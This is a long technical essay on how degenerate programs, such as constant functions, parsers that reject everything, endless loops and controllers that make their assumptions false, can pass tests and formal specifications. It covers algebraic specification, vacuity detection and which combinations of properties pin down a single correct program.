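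Every constant function passes the first three relations and fails the fourth. But correct addition satisfied the fourth in only 99% of the tests, because 0 + 0 stays 0 when both numbers are multiplied. Adding the precondition that at least one number is positive stops this false alarm and still excludes constant functions. Changing "increases" to "does not decrease" would also stop it, but then every constant function would pass.

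The fourth relation doesn't hold for subtraction, because doubling both numbers in 2 − 5 changes the result from −3 to −6. Adding the same amount to both numbers, or subtracting it from both, leaves their difference unchanged, but a tester who kept only those two relations would accept a subtraction function that always returns 7.

### Invariance and orbits

We can count the functions that an invariance relation permits. Suppose a program takes a picture of two by two pixels, each black or white, and returns whether it is a chequerboard, with two diagonally opposite pixels black and the other two white. Turning the picture by 90 degrees should not change the answer.

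The four rotations, including the one that does nothing, form a *group*: performing one after another gives a rotation in the set, and another rotation in the set undoes each one. The *orbit* of a picture is the set of all pictures that rotations can turn it into. The 16 possible pictures fall into six orbits:

- all white (1 picture)
- one black pixel (4 pictures)
- two black pixels side by side (4 pictures)
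- two black pixels on a diagonal (2 pictures)
- three black pixels (4 pictures)
- all black (1 picture)

A function ignores rotations exactly when it gives the same answer throughout each orbit. If rotation never changes the answer, all the pictures in an orbit must share one, since rotations turn any of them into any other. Conversely, if each orbit has a single answer, rotating a picture can't change it, because the rotated picture is in the same orbit. Choosing an invariant function therefore means choosing one answer for each orbit. With m possible answers and k orbits, there are mᵏ such functions. (The earlier count of sorting functions used this without the name: [0, 1] and [1, 0] form one orbit, so the exponent fell from seven to six.)

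The table shows how orbits merge as we require the answer to stay the same under more changes. Swapping black and white merges the all-white orbit with the all-black one and the one-black orbit with the three-black one. If the answer must also stay the same when any single pixel changes, all the pictures end up in one orbit.

| Changes that must not affect the answer | Orbits | Yes/no functions left | Constant functions among them |
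|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 2¹⁶ = 65,536 | 2 |
| Rotation | 6 | 2⁶ = 64 | 2 |
| Rotation and swapping colours | 4 | 2⁴ = 16 | 2 |
| Rotation, swapping colours and changing one pixel | 1 | 2¹ = 2 | 2 |

Each added invariance removes functions, but "always yes" and "always no" satisfy all of them. The last requirement leaves only these two constants, and it is too strong because changing one pixel can spoil a chequerboard. Even when all the invariances are correct, a tester who adds them without any other kind of check therefore raises the share of permitted functions that are constant from 2 in 65,536 to 2 in 16.

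Requiring "yes" for a chequerboard and "no" for an all-white picture excludes both constant functions and leaves 2² = 4 of the 16 functions in the third row. One known answer for each of the other two orbits would leave only the intended function. Invariance thus cuts the number of answers a tester must supply from 16 to four, but none of those four can be derived from invariance.

Treating each orbit as a single item is an example of a *quotient*. In *Initiality, induction, and computability*, Meseguer and Goguen describe the general version, in which any rule for treating items as equivalent can replace the group. An operation carries over to the classes of equivalent items only if equivalent inputs always give equivalent results. For example, if we treat whole numbers as equivalent when their difference is divisible by 8, we can still ask whether a class is odd, because its members are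 all odd or all even. If we used 3 instead of 8, then 1 and 4 would be in the same class although only 1 is odd, so we couldn't call the class odd or even.

### A library in which every tree is empty

The rule about constants applies to one function at a time. When a specification covers a library of functions, they can degenerate together, and even a relation that mentions an input may fail to catch them.

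Hughes's example library stores keys and their values in a search tree. Four of its operations return trees. They create an empty tree, insert a key, delete a key, and combine two trees. Each has a validity check that tests whether the keys in the returned tree are in the right order. Hughes remarks that if all four operations always returned the empty tree, every validity check would pass, because an empty tree has no keys to be out of order.

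His 16 metamorphic properties do little better against this library. The twelve that compare two trees all pass. One of these requires that combining the empty tree with a tree t gives t. A function that always returns the empty tree would fail this property for any nonempty t, but the generator builds its random trees with the library's own insert operation, so every t is empty too.

The other four properties use *find*. If *find* works correctly, it reports every key missing in the always-empty library, and three of the four properties still pass. The fourth requires that looking up k after inserting key k′ with value v′ gives v′ if the two keys are equal. The always-empty library fails this only in tests where the keys match, which Hughes puts at about 3.3% of cases for random integers. With this library, a property that looks up the key it just inserted fails on every test.

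Hughes also suggests checking that an insertion never makes a tree smaller, to catch operations that lose data. The always-empty library passes because its trees have size 0 before and after every insertion. It would fail a check that inserting a new key increases the size by one.

### The one-element model

The same problem arose in *algebraic specification*, a field of computer science that began in the 1970s. An algebraic specification names types of data and operations on them, and gives equations that the operations must satisfy. A *model* is any choice of data and operations that satisfies the equations, so models correspond to permitted programs.

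Every set of equations has a model in which each type contains exactly one value. Each operation then has only one possible result, so both sides of every equation are equal. In the lecture slides *Loose Specifications*, Schreiner states the result for conditional equations too, which have the form "if these equations hold, then so does this one". They are true in the one-element model because their conclusions are always true. Even an equation with the input x alone on one side, such as f(f(x)) = x, holds because x is the only value.

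Zilles (1982), in *A Look at Algebraic Specifications*, gives the example of a library that can create an empty set of integers, insert or remove an integer, and check whether a set contains a given integer. The smallest version has one truth value (False), one integer (0) and one set (the empty set). The only possible check is whether the empty set contains 0, and the result is False. If an equation requires the result True after an insertion, this version can satisfy it by letting "True" and "False" name the same value.

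The one-element model also satisfies the usual equations for arithmetic. A *ring* is a system with addition and multiplication that obey familiar laws, as the integers do. Srinivas (1990), in *Algebraic Specification*, observes that a ring containing only 0 obeys all these laws, with 0 + 0 = 0, 0 × 0 = 0 and −0 = 0. In this ring, 1 is another name for 0. Adding the axiom 0 ≠ 1 excludes it, and Srinivas lists excluding trivial models among the main uses of such inequalities.

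For software, the standard inequality is True ≠ False, which can also force values of other types to differ. In the set library, suppose the equations require that the empty set doesn't contain 0 but that it does after we insert 0. The sets before and after the insertion must differ, because otherwise checking for 0 would give the same result for both, and True would equal False. The same reasoning rules out the always-empty tree library, because *find* must report a missing key before an insertion and a value after it, and programming languages already keep those two results distinct.

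This protection covers only data that operations can turn into truth values or other distinct results. One of Schreiner's examples has truth values and lists, but no operation that takes a list and returns a truth value. Even if True ≠ False is required there, all the lists can still be the same value. He adds one axiom that the empty list differs from any list built by adding an element to the front, and another that two lists built this way are equal only if their first elements and remaining lists are equal.

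Programmers can test with a one-element type by accident. An exercise file from Chalmers, a Swedish university, warns students that QuickCheck accepts the false property that reversing a list never changes it. If the programmer doesn't state what the lists contain, the Haskell system can choose a type with only one value. All lists of the same length are then identical, so no test on them could distinguish a correct reverse function from the identity. Declaring that the lists contain integers solves the problem.

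### No junk, no confusion

Inequalities exclude the one-element model, but other unwanted models can remain. Schreiner gives an example for counting, with a starting value 0 and an operation that moves to the next number. The model has only two numbers, and the operation swaps them, so applying it twice to 0 gives 0 again.

Many specification languages avoid having to list every inequality by changing which models count. Meseguer and Goguen explain the idea with two conditions, which they credit to Burstall and Goguen:

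- *No junk*: every value can be built from the constants and operations that the specification names.
- *No confusion*: two values are the same only if the equations prove that they are.

The two-number model has no junk, but it has confusion, because it treats 0 and 2 as equal although no equation makes them so. The one-element model is the extreme case of confusion. An extra number that counting from 0 never reaches would be junk. Meseguer and Goguen show that having no junk and no confusion determines a model completely, apart from the names of its values. This is the *initial* model, and Zilles explains that it maps to any other model in exactly one way that respects the operations. In the opposite direction, every algebra with the same operations maps to the one-element model in exactly one way, by sending everything to its single value, as Martins notes in *ACM in software Development*.

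Under the equations for sets of integers, inserting 1 and then 2 gives the same set as inserting 2 and then 1, and inserting 1 twice gives the same set as inserting it once. No equation makes {1} equal to {2}, so they are different sets in the initial model, even though nobody wrote an inequality between them.

A tester can't get the same benefit by running the equations as tests. Those tests check that values are equal where the equations require it, but "no confusion" requires every other pair of values to differ. The tester has to check some of these pairs directly, for example by confirming that {1} contains 1 and {2} does not.

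Some programming languages build data from *free constructors*, which give each value exactly one way of being built. This rules out some degenerate cases. For example, the tree type in Hughes's Haskell library has one constructor for an empty tree and another for a branch, and Haskell guarantees that an empty tree never equals a branch. But the library's insert operation is an ordinary function, so this guarantee doesn't stop it from returning the empty tree every time.

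## What happens when a program can refuse, fail or never finish?

The constant functions and the identity return an output for every input, so a check always has an output to examine. Other programs can report an error, crash or run forever. They can still satisfy many properties, because many have the form "if A, then B", which is true whenever A is false. If A is never true, the property is *vacuously satisfied*, whatever B requires.

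An ordinary precondition depends only on the input, so the program can't affect it. But if a precondition depends on what the program does, the program can pass the check by keeping the precondition false.

### A parser that rejects everything

A parser turns text into structured data, such as "2+3" into a sum with the parts 2 and 3, and reports an error if the text is malformed. A printer turns the data back into text. One common property is that if parsing succeeds, printing the result gives back the input. A parser that rejects every text satisfies this property. A parser that always crashes also satisfies it if the test skips crashed runs.

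The opposite direction has no precondition, so parsing the text print(v) must succeed and return v for every value v. The parser that rejects everything fails this check on the first test.

If the printer is correct and each value has only one valid spelling, exactly one parser satisfies both properties. When a text is the printed form of some v, the second property requires the parser to return v. When a text is not the printed form of any value, the parser must reject it, because the first property requires any result w to satisfy print(w) = text. But if the printer is also under test, both programs can use the same wrong notation, such as writing every subtraction backwards, and still pass.

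A tester can also set a minimum acceptance rate. If the tester knows that all the sample texts are valid, the parser should accept every one. With an unsorted mixture of valid and malformed texts, the tester has to set a lower minimum, which a parser may reach by accepting only the easy texts. For example, if 60% of the texts are single numbers, a parser that accepts nothing else passes a 50% minimum.

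### Partial correctness and endless loops

*Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (Lamport, 1977) defines a program as *partially correct* if, when started with a correct input, it cannot stop without producing the correct output. An endless loop never stops, so it is partially correct for every task.

Proofs about programs often use the notation {P} C {Q}. Wang and colleagues define this to mean that if an input meets the precondition P and the program C terminates on it, the output meets the postcondition Q. Suppose C is the loop "while true, do nothing". The usual proof rule for loops lets us assume that the loop's condition is false once the loop ends. Here the condition is "true", so we can assume that true is false, and any Q follows from that contradiction. A proof checker that required only this kind of correctness, called partial correctness, would therefore accept the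 loop as a sorting function or a route-finder.

The remedy is to also require a proof that the program terminates. The programmer names a whole number that never goes below zero and shows that it falls on every pass through the loop, which is impossible for the endless loop. For a maximum function, this number can be the count of elements still to read. It starts at the length of the list and falls by one each time, so the loop must end.

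Tests can't run forever, so they use a time limit. The limit catches endless loops, but it also rejects correct programs that need more time.

### Safety and liveness

Many programs, such as operating systems, are not supposed to terminate. Lamport recalls in *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* (2024) that he therefore had to generalise partial correctness and termination. He called the generalisations *safety* and *liveness*. Owicki and Lamport (1982) write that a safety property states that "something bad never happens" and a liveness property that "something good eventually does happen".

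Suppose several processes share a printer, and two printing at once would mix their pages. The safety property is that no two processes print at the same time. Lamport points out in *Session 9 Liveness* that an algorithm in which no process ever prints satisfies this property trivially. Lamport (2025) makes the point more generally in *A Science of Concurrent Programs*: "A program that does nothing satisfies most safety properties".

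A program can also end up doing nothing by accident. In one of the book's examples, each of two processes raises a flag, waits until the other's flag is down, and then enters the section of code that only one may run at a time. The two processes are never in that section together, but if both raise their flags before either checks the other's, both wait forever.

A liveness property can require that whenever some process is waiting to print, some process eventually prints. This excludes both the algorithm that never prints and the one with the flags, but it still allows one process to wait forever while others print repeatedly. Requiring that every waiting process eventually prints excludes this too. Even that property holds vacuously if no process ever asks to print, so a test has to include print requests.

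Finite tests can refute only safety properties. If two processes must never print at once, a run in which they do proves the violation. But a finite test can't refute the property that a process eventually prints, because the process may still print after the test ends. "Prints within a minute" is a safety property, because after a minute the tester can see whether the process has printed.

Lamport, in a retrospective, credits Alpern and Schneider with showing that every correctness property of individual runs combines a safety property with a liveness property. A specification made only of safety properties therefore leaves out whatever the program must eventually do.

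### Discarded test cases

A property-based test typically discards generated inputs that fail the property's precondition. This can remove most of the hard cases even when the precondition is correct.

Suppose a function requires a sorted list, and the generator chooses a length from 0 to 5 with equal probability and fills the list with distinct numbers in random order. A list of n distinct numbers is sorted with probability 1/n!.

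| Length | Chance of being in order | Share of the lists kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 1 | 1 | 36.8% |
| 2 | 1/2 | 18.4% |
| 3 | 1/6 | 6.1% |
| 4 | 1/24 | 1.5% |
| 5 | 1/120 | 0.3% |

The test keeps 45% of the lists, but nearly three quarters of those have at most one element. The short lists in Claessen and Hughes's insertion test had the same cause. A tester should therefore count how many cases of each kind are kept, as well as how many cases are discarded. Here the tester can also avoid discarding lists by starting from a random number and repeatedly adding random non-negative amounts, which always gives an ordered list.

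The problem is worse if the program under test evaluates the precondition. Suppose a library has one function that checks whether a list is sorted and another that searches sorted lists. The test requires that if a list is sorted and contains x, the search finds x. If the library's sortedness check wrongly returns "no" for every list longer than two elements, the test discards those lists, and a search that looks only at the first and last elements passes. The tester can prevent this by writing a separate sortedness check. Counting the lengths of the lists that the test keeps would also reveal the fault.

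A precondition can also exclude the case that matters. Hughes considers the property that inserting two keys into a search tree in either order gives the same contents. This property fails when the keys are equal, because the later value should replace the earlier one. Adding the precondition that the keys differ makes the property true, but an insertion that never updates an existing key then passes too. Hughes's stronger version includes the case of equal keys and states what should happen in it.

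Random inputs almost never meet some preconditions. To check that insertion treats equivalent trees alike, for example, Hughes needs two trees with the same contents. He shuffles a list of keys and values, then builds one tree from the original order and one from the shuffled order, so every pair meets the precondition.

### Generators that call the code under test

Hughes's generator builds its trees with the library's own insertion function, so if that function always returns the empty tree, the other tests run only on empty trees. A deletion function that returns its tree unchanged then passes because there is nothing to delete, and a function that should combine two trees passes even if it always returns the first. Tests that look up a newly inserted key do fail, but their error messages don't indicate that the passes for deletion and combination are worthless.

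The dependence can also cause false alarms. When Hughes planted a fault that made insertion create duplicate keys, the validity checks on deletion and combination failed too. Both functions were correct but had received invalid trees. He recommends a separate property that checks whether every generated tree is valid, so that the tester knows to repair the generator first.

That property doesn't catch the insertion function that always returns the empty tree, because the empty tree is valid. Counting the empty trees does catch it. Hughes labelled a million test cases by kind and found that about 5% of the trees were empty. With the faulty insertion, all of them would be.

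The same labels showed that a randomly chosen key was missing from the tree in 79% of cases. As a result, many tests checked little more than whether an absent key stayed absent. Drawing keys from a smaller range reduced that share to 45%.

A generator can build test trees without calling the insertion function, so a fault in that function can't leave them empty. It can take a set of different keys, choose one for the root, put the smaller keys in the left branch and the larger ones in the right, and repeat this within each branch. Hughes regards building trees directly as more complicated and error-prone, and often no more effective. A tester who keeps the simpler generator, which builds trees by insertion, can check it by inserting n different keys and counting the keys in the result with code that doesn't come from the library.

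### Controllers that break their own assumptions

*Reactive synthesis* automatically builds a controller from a specification of the form "if the environment meets its assumptions, the system meets its guarantees". The controller acts on the environment, so it may be able to make the assumptions false. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) compare such a controller to a coach who promises to win if no player gets injured, and then injures one of the team's own players.

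*Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis* (Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck, 2019) gives an example with two robots in a maze three cells wide and two high. Walls separate the two rows except in the middle column. The controlled robot must keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners. The specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the lower left and upper right corners.

The synthesis tool Slugs produced a controller that waits for the other robot to go up, then moves its own robot into the lower left corner and keeps it there forever. If the other robot doesn't set off at once, the controller parks its robot in the middle passage instead. In both cases the other robot can no longer complete its rounds. The specification assumes that it can, so it no longer requires anything of the controller. Majumdar and colleagues write that synthesis tools regularly produce such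 controllers.

Whether a guarantee is a safety or a liveness property affects which of these tricks work. Bloem and colleagues describe an environment that must keep making requests but may not repeat one before the controller grants it. A controller that never grants anything makes it impossible for the environment to meet both assumptions. GR(1), a widely used form of synthesis, rules out this controller if the guarantee is to grant each request in the next step, because the controller breaks that safety guarantee before the environment has broken any safety assumption. If the guarantee is only to grant each request eventually, the controller never reaches a point where it has broken the guarantee, so it still passes.

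Majumdar and colleagues require that at every point the environment still has some way to continue that meets its assumptions. Requiring the assumptions and the guarantees to both hold would be too strong, since the other robot might stand still. The parked robot violates their requirement, because no future moves could take the other robot back to its corner. With the requirement added, their algorithm produced a controller that waits for the other robot to pass and then crosses. The requirement depends on what could have happened at each point as well as what did, so no condition on single runs can replace it. The worst-case running time still grows with the square of the number of states, as in ordinary GR(1) synthesis.

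A controller that leaves the environment free can still stop working when the environment breaks an assumption on its own. *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games* (Krishna, Mallik and Suman, 2026) describes a cleaning robot that must keep visiting every room, provided every door keeps opening. If one door stays shut, the robot satisfies the specification even if it cleans nothing.

Their method prepares a strategy for every possible set of working doors. Each strategy visits as many rooms as possible without blocking a door. While running, the robot estimates which doors keep opening and increasingly favours the matching strategy. They prove that the robot settles on the best strategy if its movements don't affect which doors keep opening and the waits between openings have an upper limit. The number of sets doubles with each extra door, so ten doors require 1,024 strategies.

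### Vacuity detection

A *model checker* determines whether every possible run of a modelled system satisfies a property. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (2010) gives the example "every request is eventually acknowledged", which a system satisfies if it never makes a request. Passing the check therefore doesn't guarantee that the system meets the intended requirement.

*Vacuity detection* looks for such passes by changing part of the property and checking it again. For example, we can replace "acknowledged" with something impossible. The altered property fails if the system makes even one request, so if it still passes, there were no requests, and the original pass is no evidence that the system acknowledges them. The same change exposes the robot that parks in the maze. Its controller breaks the assumption in every run, so the specification would hold even with an impossible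 guarantee.

Wang and colleagues apply a similar idea to specifications written by language models. They use the proof checker to try to prove that no input satisfies the precondition, as when it requires a list to be non-empty and have length 0. If the proof succeeds, every program satisfies the specification. A failed attempt doesn't show that some input satisfies the precondition, because the checker may have missed a proof.

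Ben-David, Copty and colleagues say in *Vacuity in practice* that some definitions of vacuity take a lot of computation to check, and that users don't consider every vacuous pass a problem. For instance, it may be correct for a system never to make a certain request.

Commercial model checkers include vacuity detection as standard, but *Bounded Loops* (2026) notes that nothing equivalent exists for the test suites and commands that usually decide whether an AI agent has finished a task. A tester can do a simple version by hand. For the parser, the tester runs the altered property "if parsing succeeds, then 0 = 1" and expects it to fail. If it passes, the parser accepted none of the test inputs. However, a parser that accepts only the text "0" also makes the altered property fail as soon as the generator produces that text, so this check misses it. To expose that parser, the tester needs other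 texts that they know are valid.

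## Which combinations of properties leave only one program?

If a specification permits only the right output for each input, no degenerate program can meet it. For sorting, it is enough to require that the output be in order and contain each element as many times as the input does. For other tasks, a tester can write a postcondition with only one solution, relate the output for each input to the output for a smaller one, combine a general law with a few known values, or compare the program with a simpler one.

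### Postconditions with one solution

A postcondition R fixes the output if, for every allowed input x, some output satisfies R and any two outputs that satisfy it are equal:

R(x, a) and R(x, b) ⇒ a = b.

To check whether a postcondition permits only one output for each input, a tester assumes that outputs a and b both satisfy it for the same input and tries to prove them equal. A failed attempt often reveals a second permitted output, and some tools search for one automatically.

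Take the square root of a whole number n, rounded down. The result r must be a whole number, not negative, such that

r² ≤ n < (r + 1)².

For nonnegative integers n and r, the integer square root condition is r² ≤ n < (r + 1)². The left inequality alone permits a program that always returns 0, and the right one alone permits a program that returns n unchanged. For n = 10, the left inequality permits 0, 1, 2 and 3, the right one permits 3 and everything above it, and only 3 satisfies both. To prove that no n has two valid results, suppose that r and a larger integer s both satisfy the condition. Since s is at least r + 1, s² is at least (r + 1)², which is greater than n, and this contradicts s² ≤ n.

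A long list of properties can be weaker than a short one. F# for Fun and Profit's *The EDFH is defeated once again*, named after the malicious "Enterprise Developer from Hell", shows this with run-length encoding. This form of compression replaces each run of a repeated character with the character and a count, so "aabbcd" becomes a2 b2 c1 d1. The tutorial starts with four properties:

- The output contains the input's characters in the same order.
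- Neighbouring runs have different characters.
- The counts add up to the length of the input.
- Reversing the input reverses the output.

A wrong program passed 10,000 tests of all four properties. When the input has at least four runs, the program looks at the first two and the last two. If both runs in a pair are longer than one character, it splits them and interleaves the pieces. It turns "aabbcd" into a1 b1 a1 b1 c1 d1, which is the code for "ababcd". The first property allows this because a, b, c and d still appear in that order, with extra characters among them.

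The tutorial ends with only two properties. Decoding the output must give back the input, and neighbouring runs must have different characters and positive counts. The wrong program failed the decoding check after two tests. Both properties are needed, because decoding alone would allow a program that gives every character its own run, and the condition on runs alone would allow one that returns no runs.

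If the decoder writes out each run, only one encoder satisfies both properties. The first run must contain the text's first character. A count that was too high would make the text decode wrongly, and one that was too low would require the next run to use the same character, which the second property forbids. The same argument then applies to the rest of the text.

The tutorial specifies the encoder and decoder as a pair and invites readers to break the specification. Both properties still hold if the encoder reverses the text before encoding it and the decoder reverses it back, even though "aab" then becomes b1 a2 instead of a2 b1. To exclude this pair, the tester has to specify the decoder separately.

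### Laws that reduce each input to a smaller one

Two laws determine the length of every list: the empty list has length 0, and adding an element increases the length by 1. We can find the length of any list by removing elements one at a time until none are left. Without the law for the empty list, a program could return the length plus 7 and still satisfy the other law.

The steps must also lead from every input to a case with a known answer. Suppose f(0) = 0 and f(n + 2) = f(n) + 2 for every whole number n ≥ 0. These laws require f(n) = n for even n, but a program can still return n + 7 for every odd n, because steps of two from an odd number never reach 0.

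Hughes uses this method, which he credits to Claessen, to specify the union of two search trees:

- union(empty, u) = u.
- union(insert(k, v, t), u) has the same contents as insert(k, v, union(t, u)).

Suppose the first tree stores a under key 1 and b under key 2, while the second tree, u, stores c under key 2 and d under key 3. The first tree is insert(1, a, insert(2, b, empty)). Applying the second law twice moves both insertions outside the union and leaves union(empty, u), which equals u. The result is insert(1, a, insert(2, b, u)), which stores a, b and d under keys 1, 2 and 3. Inserting b replaces c, so the laws also determine that the first tree takes priority when both contain a key.

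This argument requires insertion to treat trees with the same contents alike, because the second law determines only the contents of the result. It also tacitly assumes that inserting a key into a smaller tree can produce every non-empty tree. If deletion leaves a key in place and marks it as deleted, no series of insertions can produce the marked tree, so the two laws don't determine what union does with it.

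To test the assumption, Hughes wrote a function that lists the insertions needed to rebuild a tree, with each key before the keys below it. The test rebuilds the tree and checks that its shape and contents match the original. This test could never fail on trees from his generator, because the generator builds them by insertion, so he also runs it on trees that deletion and union return.

The laws for union are only as good as the insertion function. In the library where every operation returns the empty tree, both laws hold. Insertion needs its own laws, which can describe what a lookup finds:

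- Looking up any key in the empty tree finds nothing.
- After an insertion of value v under key k, looking up k gives v, and looking up any other key gives the same result as before.

These laws determine the result of every lookup in any tree built by insertion. Hughes relates this to Guttag and Horning's *sufficient completeness*, which requires a specification to determine the result of every operation that reads data from the structure.

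### General laws and known values

There are 12¹², or about 8.9 trillion, functions that take a whole number from 0 to 11 and return a number in the same range. If addition wraps around as on a clock, only 12 of them are additive, meaning that f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for all x and y. As with ordinary whole numbers, each additive function multiplies its input by a fixed number, f(1), which here has 12 possible values. In general, additivity modulo n leaves n functions, and also requiring f(1) = 1 leaves only the one that returns its input unchanged.

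Some known values rule out fewer functions than others. Modulo 12, f(6) = 6 leaves six functions, because 6c equals 6 for every odd c. But f(5) = 5 leaves only one, because 5 and 12 have no common factor above 1.

Narrowing the candidates to one program can require several known outputs as well as a property. Moshkovitz (2016), in *Linearity Testing*, considers functions that take n bits, return one bit, and are additive modulo 2. Every input other than all zeros is a sum of inputs that contain a single 1, so the outputs for those n inputs determine the function. For three bits, additivity reduces the 2⁸ = 256 possible functions to 2³ = 8, and knowing the outputs for 100, 010 and 001 leaves one.

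The same approach works for run-length encoding. F# for Fun and Profit adds the law that encoding two joined texts must give the same result as encoding each separately and joining the codes, merging the two runs that meet if they have the same character. According to the tutorial, a program that always returns no runs obeys this law. But if the tester also requires no runs for the empty text and a single run of x with length 1 for any single character x, only the correct encoder remains, because every longer text can be built by joining single characters.

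### Agreement with a model program

A tester can also compare the program with a simpler one that does the same job, called a model. For search trees, Hughes uses an ordered list of keys and values. His test inserts a key into a tree and converts the result to a list. It also converts the original tree to a list and inserts the key there. The two lists must match. With one such property for each operation, the specification fixes the contents of every tree and the result of every lookup.

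The always-empty library fails the insertion test every time, because its tree gives an empty list while the model's list contains the new key. Hughes's first version of this test also failed on correct tree code, because the list insertion function he borrowed from Haskell's standard library kept the old entry when a key was already present. He had to delete that entry first.

However, Hughes warns that in complex cases the model may take a lot of work to write, or may contain the same mistakes as the real code.

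### Three properties of addition

F# for Fun and Profit's story of the malicious developer shows how easily a tester can mistake a plausible set of properties for a complete one. After catching the program that always returns 0, the tester has three properties for an addition function f:

- The order of the numbers doesn't matter: f(x, y) = f(y, x).
- Adding 1 twice is the same as adding 2: f(1, f(1, x)) = f(2, x).
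- Adding 0 changes nothing: f(0, x) = x.

The tutorial claims that these properties "force the EDFH to create a correct implementation" and suggests we could even define addition as anything that has them. It later withdraws the claim because of the function that multiplies large numbers, and recommends associativity instead of the second property.

The last two properties involve adding only 0, 1 or 2, so a program can satisfy all three properties on every input by adding correctly when either number is between −2 and 2 and returning 0 otherwise. If both numbers range from −20 to 20, this program gives the wrong answer for 1,260 of the 1,681 pairs, or about 75%.

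This program fails the associativity check whenever x, y and z are all above 2 and x differs from z. In that case, (x + y) + z becomes 0 + z, which is z, while x + (y + z) becomes x + 0, which is x.

Even with associativity, the specification permits a program that gives the wrong sum for most inputs. If one number is 0, the program returns the other; otherwise, it returns 2. Adding 1 twice always gives 2, and so does adding 2. The program is also associative, because both groupings of three non-zero numbers give 2, and if one of the three is 0, both groupings give the program's result for the other two.

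Replacing the second property with a step law solves the problem:

f(x, y + 1) = f(x, y) + 1.

Since order doesn't matter and adding 0 changes nothing, f(x, 0) = x. The step law, f(x, y + 1) = f(x, y) + 1, then gives f(x, 1) = x + 1, f(x, 2) = x + 2 and so on, so f(x, y) = x + y for every positive y. Applying the law in reverse gives f(x, −1) = x − 1 and so on for negative y. Only correct addition satisfies all these properties, so associativity doesn't need a separate check. The test only has to count up by one, so it doesn't use a second addition function.

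| Program | Result for 5 and 7 | Order irrelevant | 1 twice equals 2 once | Adding 0 changes nothing | Associative | Step law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always return 0 | 0 | yes | yes | no | yes | no |
| Add if either number is from −2 to 2, otherwise return 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes | no | no |
| Return the other number if one is 0, otherwise return 2 | 2 | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Add, then add 1 more | 13 | yes | no | no | yes | yes |
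| Add correctly | 12 | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |

### What random tests can guarantee

The proof for addition requires the step law to hold for every pair of numbers, but a test tries only some of them. Suppose a program returns x + y + 1 when both numbers are at least 1,000 and x + y otherwise. With 32-bit integers that wrap around on overflow, the program is wrong for about a quarter of all pairs, but it breaks the step law only when x is at least 1,000 and y is either 999 or the largest integer. A test on a random pair has about a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting such a case.

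The step law compares neighbouring inputs, so a program can have a large error but break the law at only one step. Such errors are easier to detect with a law that relates distant inputs. Associativity, for example, fails for this program in at least 1/16 of random tests.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld proved a guarantee of this kind for additivity, which computer scientists also call linearity. Their test picks random inputs u and v and checks that f(u) + f(v) = f(u + v). Bellare, Coppersmith and colleagues, in *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two*, state the result in terms of two quantities:

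- d is the fraction of inputs on which f differs from the closest additive function.
- e is the fraction of pairs u, v that fail the test.

For a function f between finite groups, such as the whole numbers modulo n under addition, a random additivity test fails with probability e ≥ 2d/9, where d is the smallest fraction of inputs on which f differs from an additive function. If d is at least 1%, each test fails with a probability of at least 1 in 450, so about 2,100 tests will expose f with 99% probability. With QuickCheck's default of 100 tests, the bound guarantees the same confidence only if d is at least 21%.

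The proof reconstructs the additive function from f by defining g(u) as the most common value of f(u + v) − f(v) over all v. If e is small enough, an overwhelming majority of choices of v give this value, g is additive, and f equals g on most inputs.

A function far from additive can still pass most tests of whether f(u) + f(v) = f(u + v). For example, let f round to the nearest multiple of 3, modulo 9. The test fails if u and v are both one above a multiple of 3, because they round down while their sum rounds up. It also fails if both are one below. The function passes in every other case, which is 7/9 of pairs, although it differs from every additive function on at least six of the nine inputs. Bellare and colleagues credit Coppersmith with an example showing that, for groups in general, 2/9 is the highest failure rate that can be guaranteed for functions far from additive. For functions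 from n bits to one bit, they prove the stronger bound that the failure rate is at least the fraction of inputs on which the function differs from the nearest additive one.

To detect a function that differs from every additive function on a fraction ε of inputs, a tester generally has to repeat the check a number of times proportional to 1/ε. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) notes that any linearity test needs at least that many function calls, up to a constant factor. Each check calls the function three times, the minimum according to Moshkovitz.

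The linearity test cannot exclude the function that always returns 0, because that function is additive. Also checking that f(1) = 1 excludes it, but a program that returns 1 for the input 1 and 0 for everything else still passes. It satisfies the added check and almost every random linearity test, since inputs drawn from a large range rarely involve the number 1.

Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld therefore added a second random check. For a program that computes remainders, *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes it as a *neighbour test*, which picks a random z and checks that f(z + 1) = f(z) + 1. The zero function always fails this test, and the program that is right only at 1 fails for every z except 0. The linearity test shows that f is close to multiplication by some constant c, and the neighbour test shows that c is 1.

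Warmbrand also gives the constants for a program that multiplies modulo R. If β is the acceptable chance of a wrong verdict, the tester proceeds as follows:

- Run 1152 · ln(4/β) linearity tests and reject the program if more than 1/144 of them fail.
- Run 32 · ln(4/β) neighbour tests and reject the program if more than 1/4 of them fail.

For β = 1%, this means 6,903 linearity tests and 192 neighbour tests. A program that is wrong on at most 1/864 of inputs then passes with at least 99% probability, and one that is wrong on at least 1/16 fails with at least 99% probability. Neither guarantee covers programs with error rates between those two.

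The neighbour test isn't needed for ordinary multiplication of whole numbers. Suppose inputs run from 0 to 15 and the test multiplies 9 and 12 by 3. The sum 9 + 12 = 21 wraps around to 5, so the test adds back the missing 16 · 3 = 48. Correct multiplication passes because 27 + 36 = 15 + 48, but the zero function fails because 0 + 0 is not 0 + 48. About half of all random pairs wrap around, so the linearity test catches the zero function by itself.

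A program that passes may still be wrong on the input a user needs, but the same law makes it possible to correct such errors. To compute f(x), a *self-corrector* picks a random r, adds the program's results for r and x − r, repeats this many times and returns the most common answer. If the program is wrong on at most a fifth of inputs, each answer is right with probability at least 3/5, because the chance that at least one of the two results is wrong is at most 2/5.

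### How many faults do properties find in practice?

In everyday testing, people rarely prove that a set of properties leaves only one program, so researchers usually measure the set by planting faults and counting how many it detects. Hughes made eight faulty versions of his search tree library, three with a fault in insertion, two in deletion and three in union. In one, insertion discards the existing tree and returns only the new key and value. In another, union is written as if every key in the first tree came before every key in the second.

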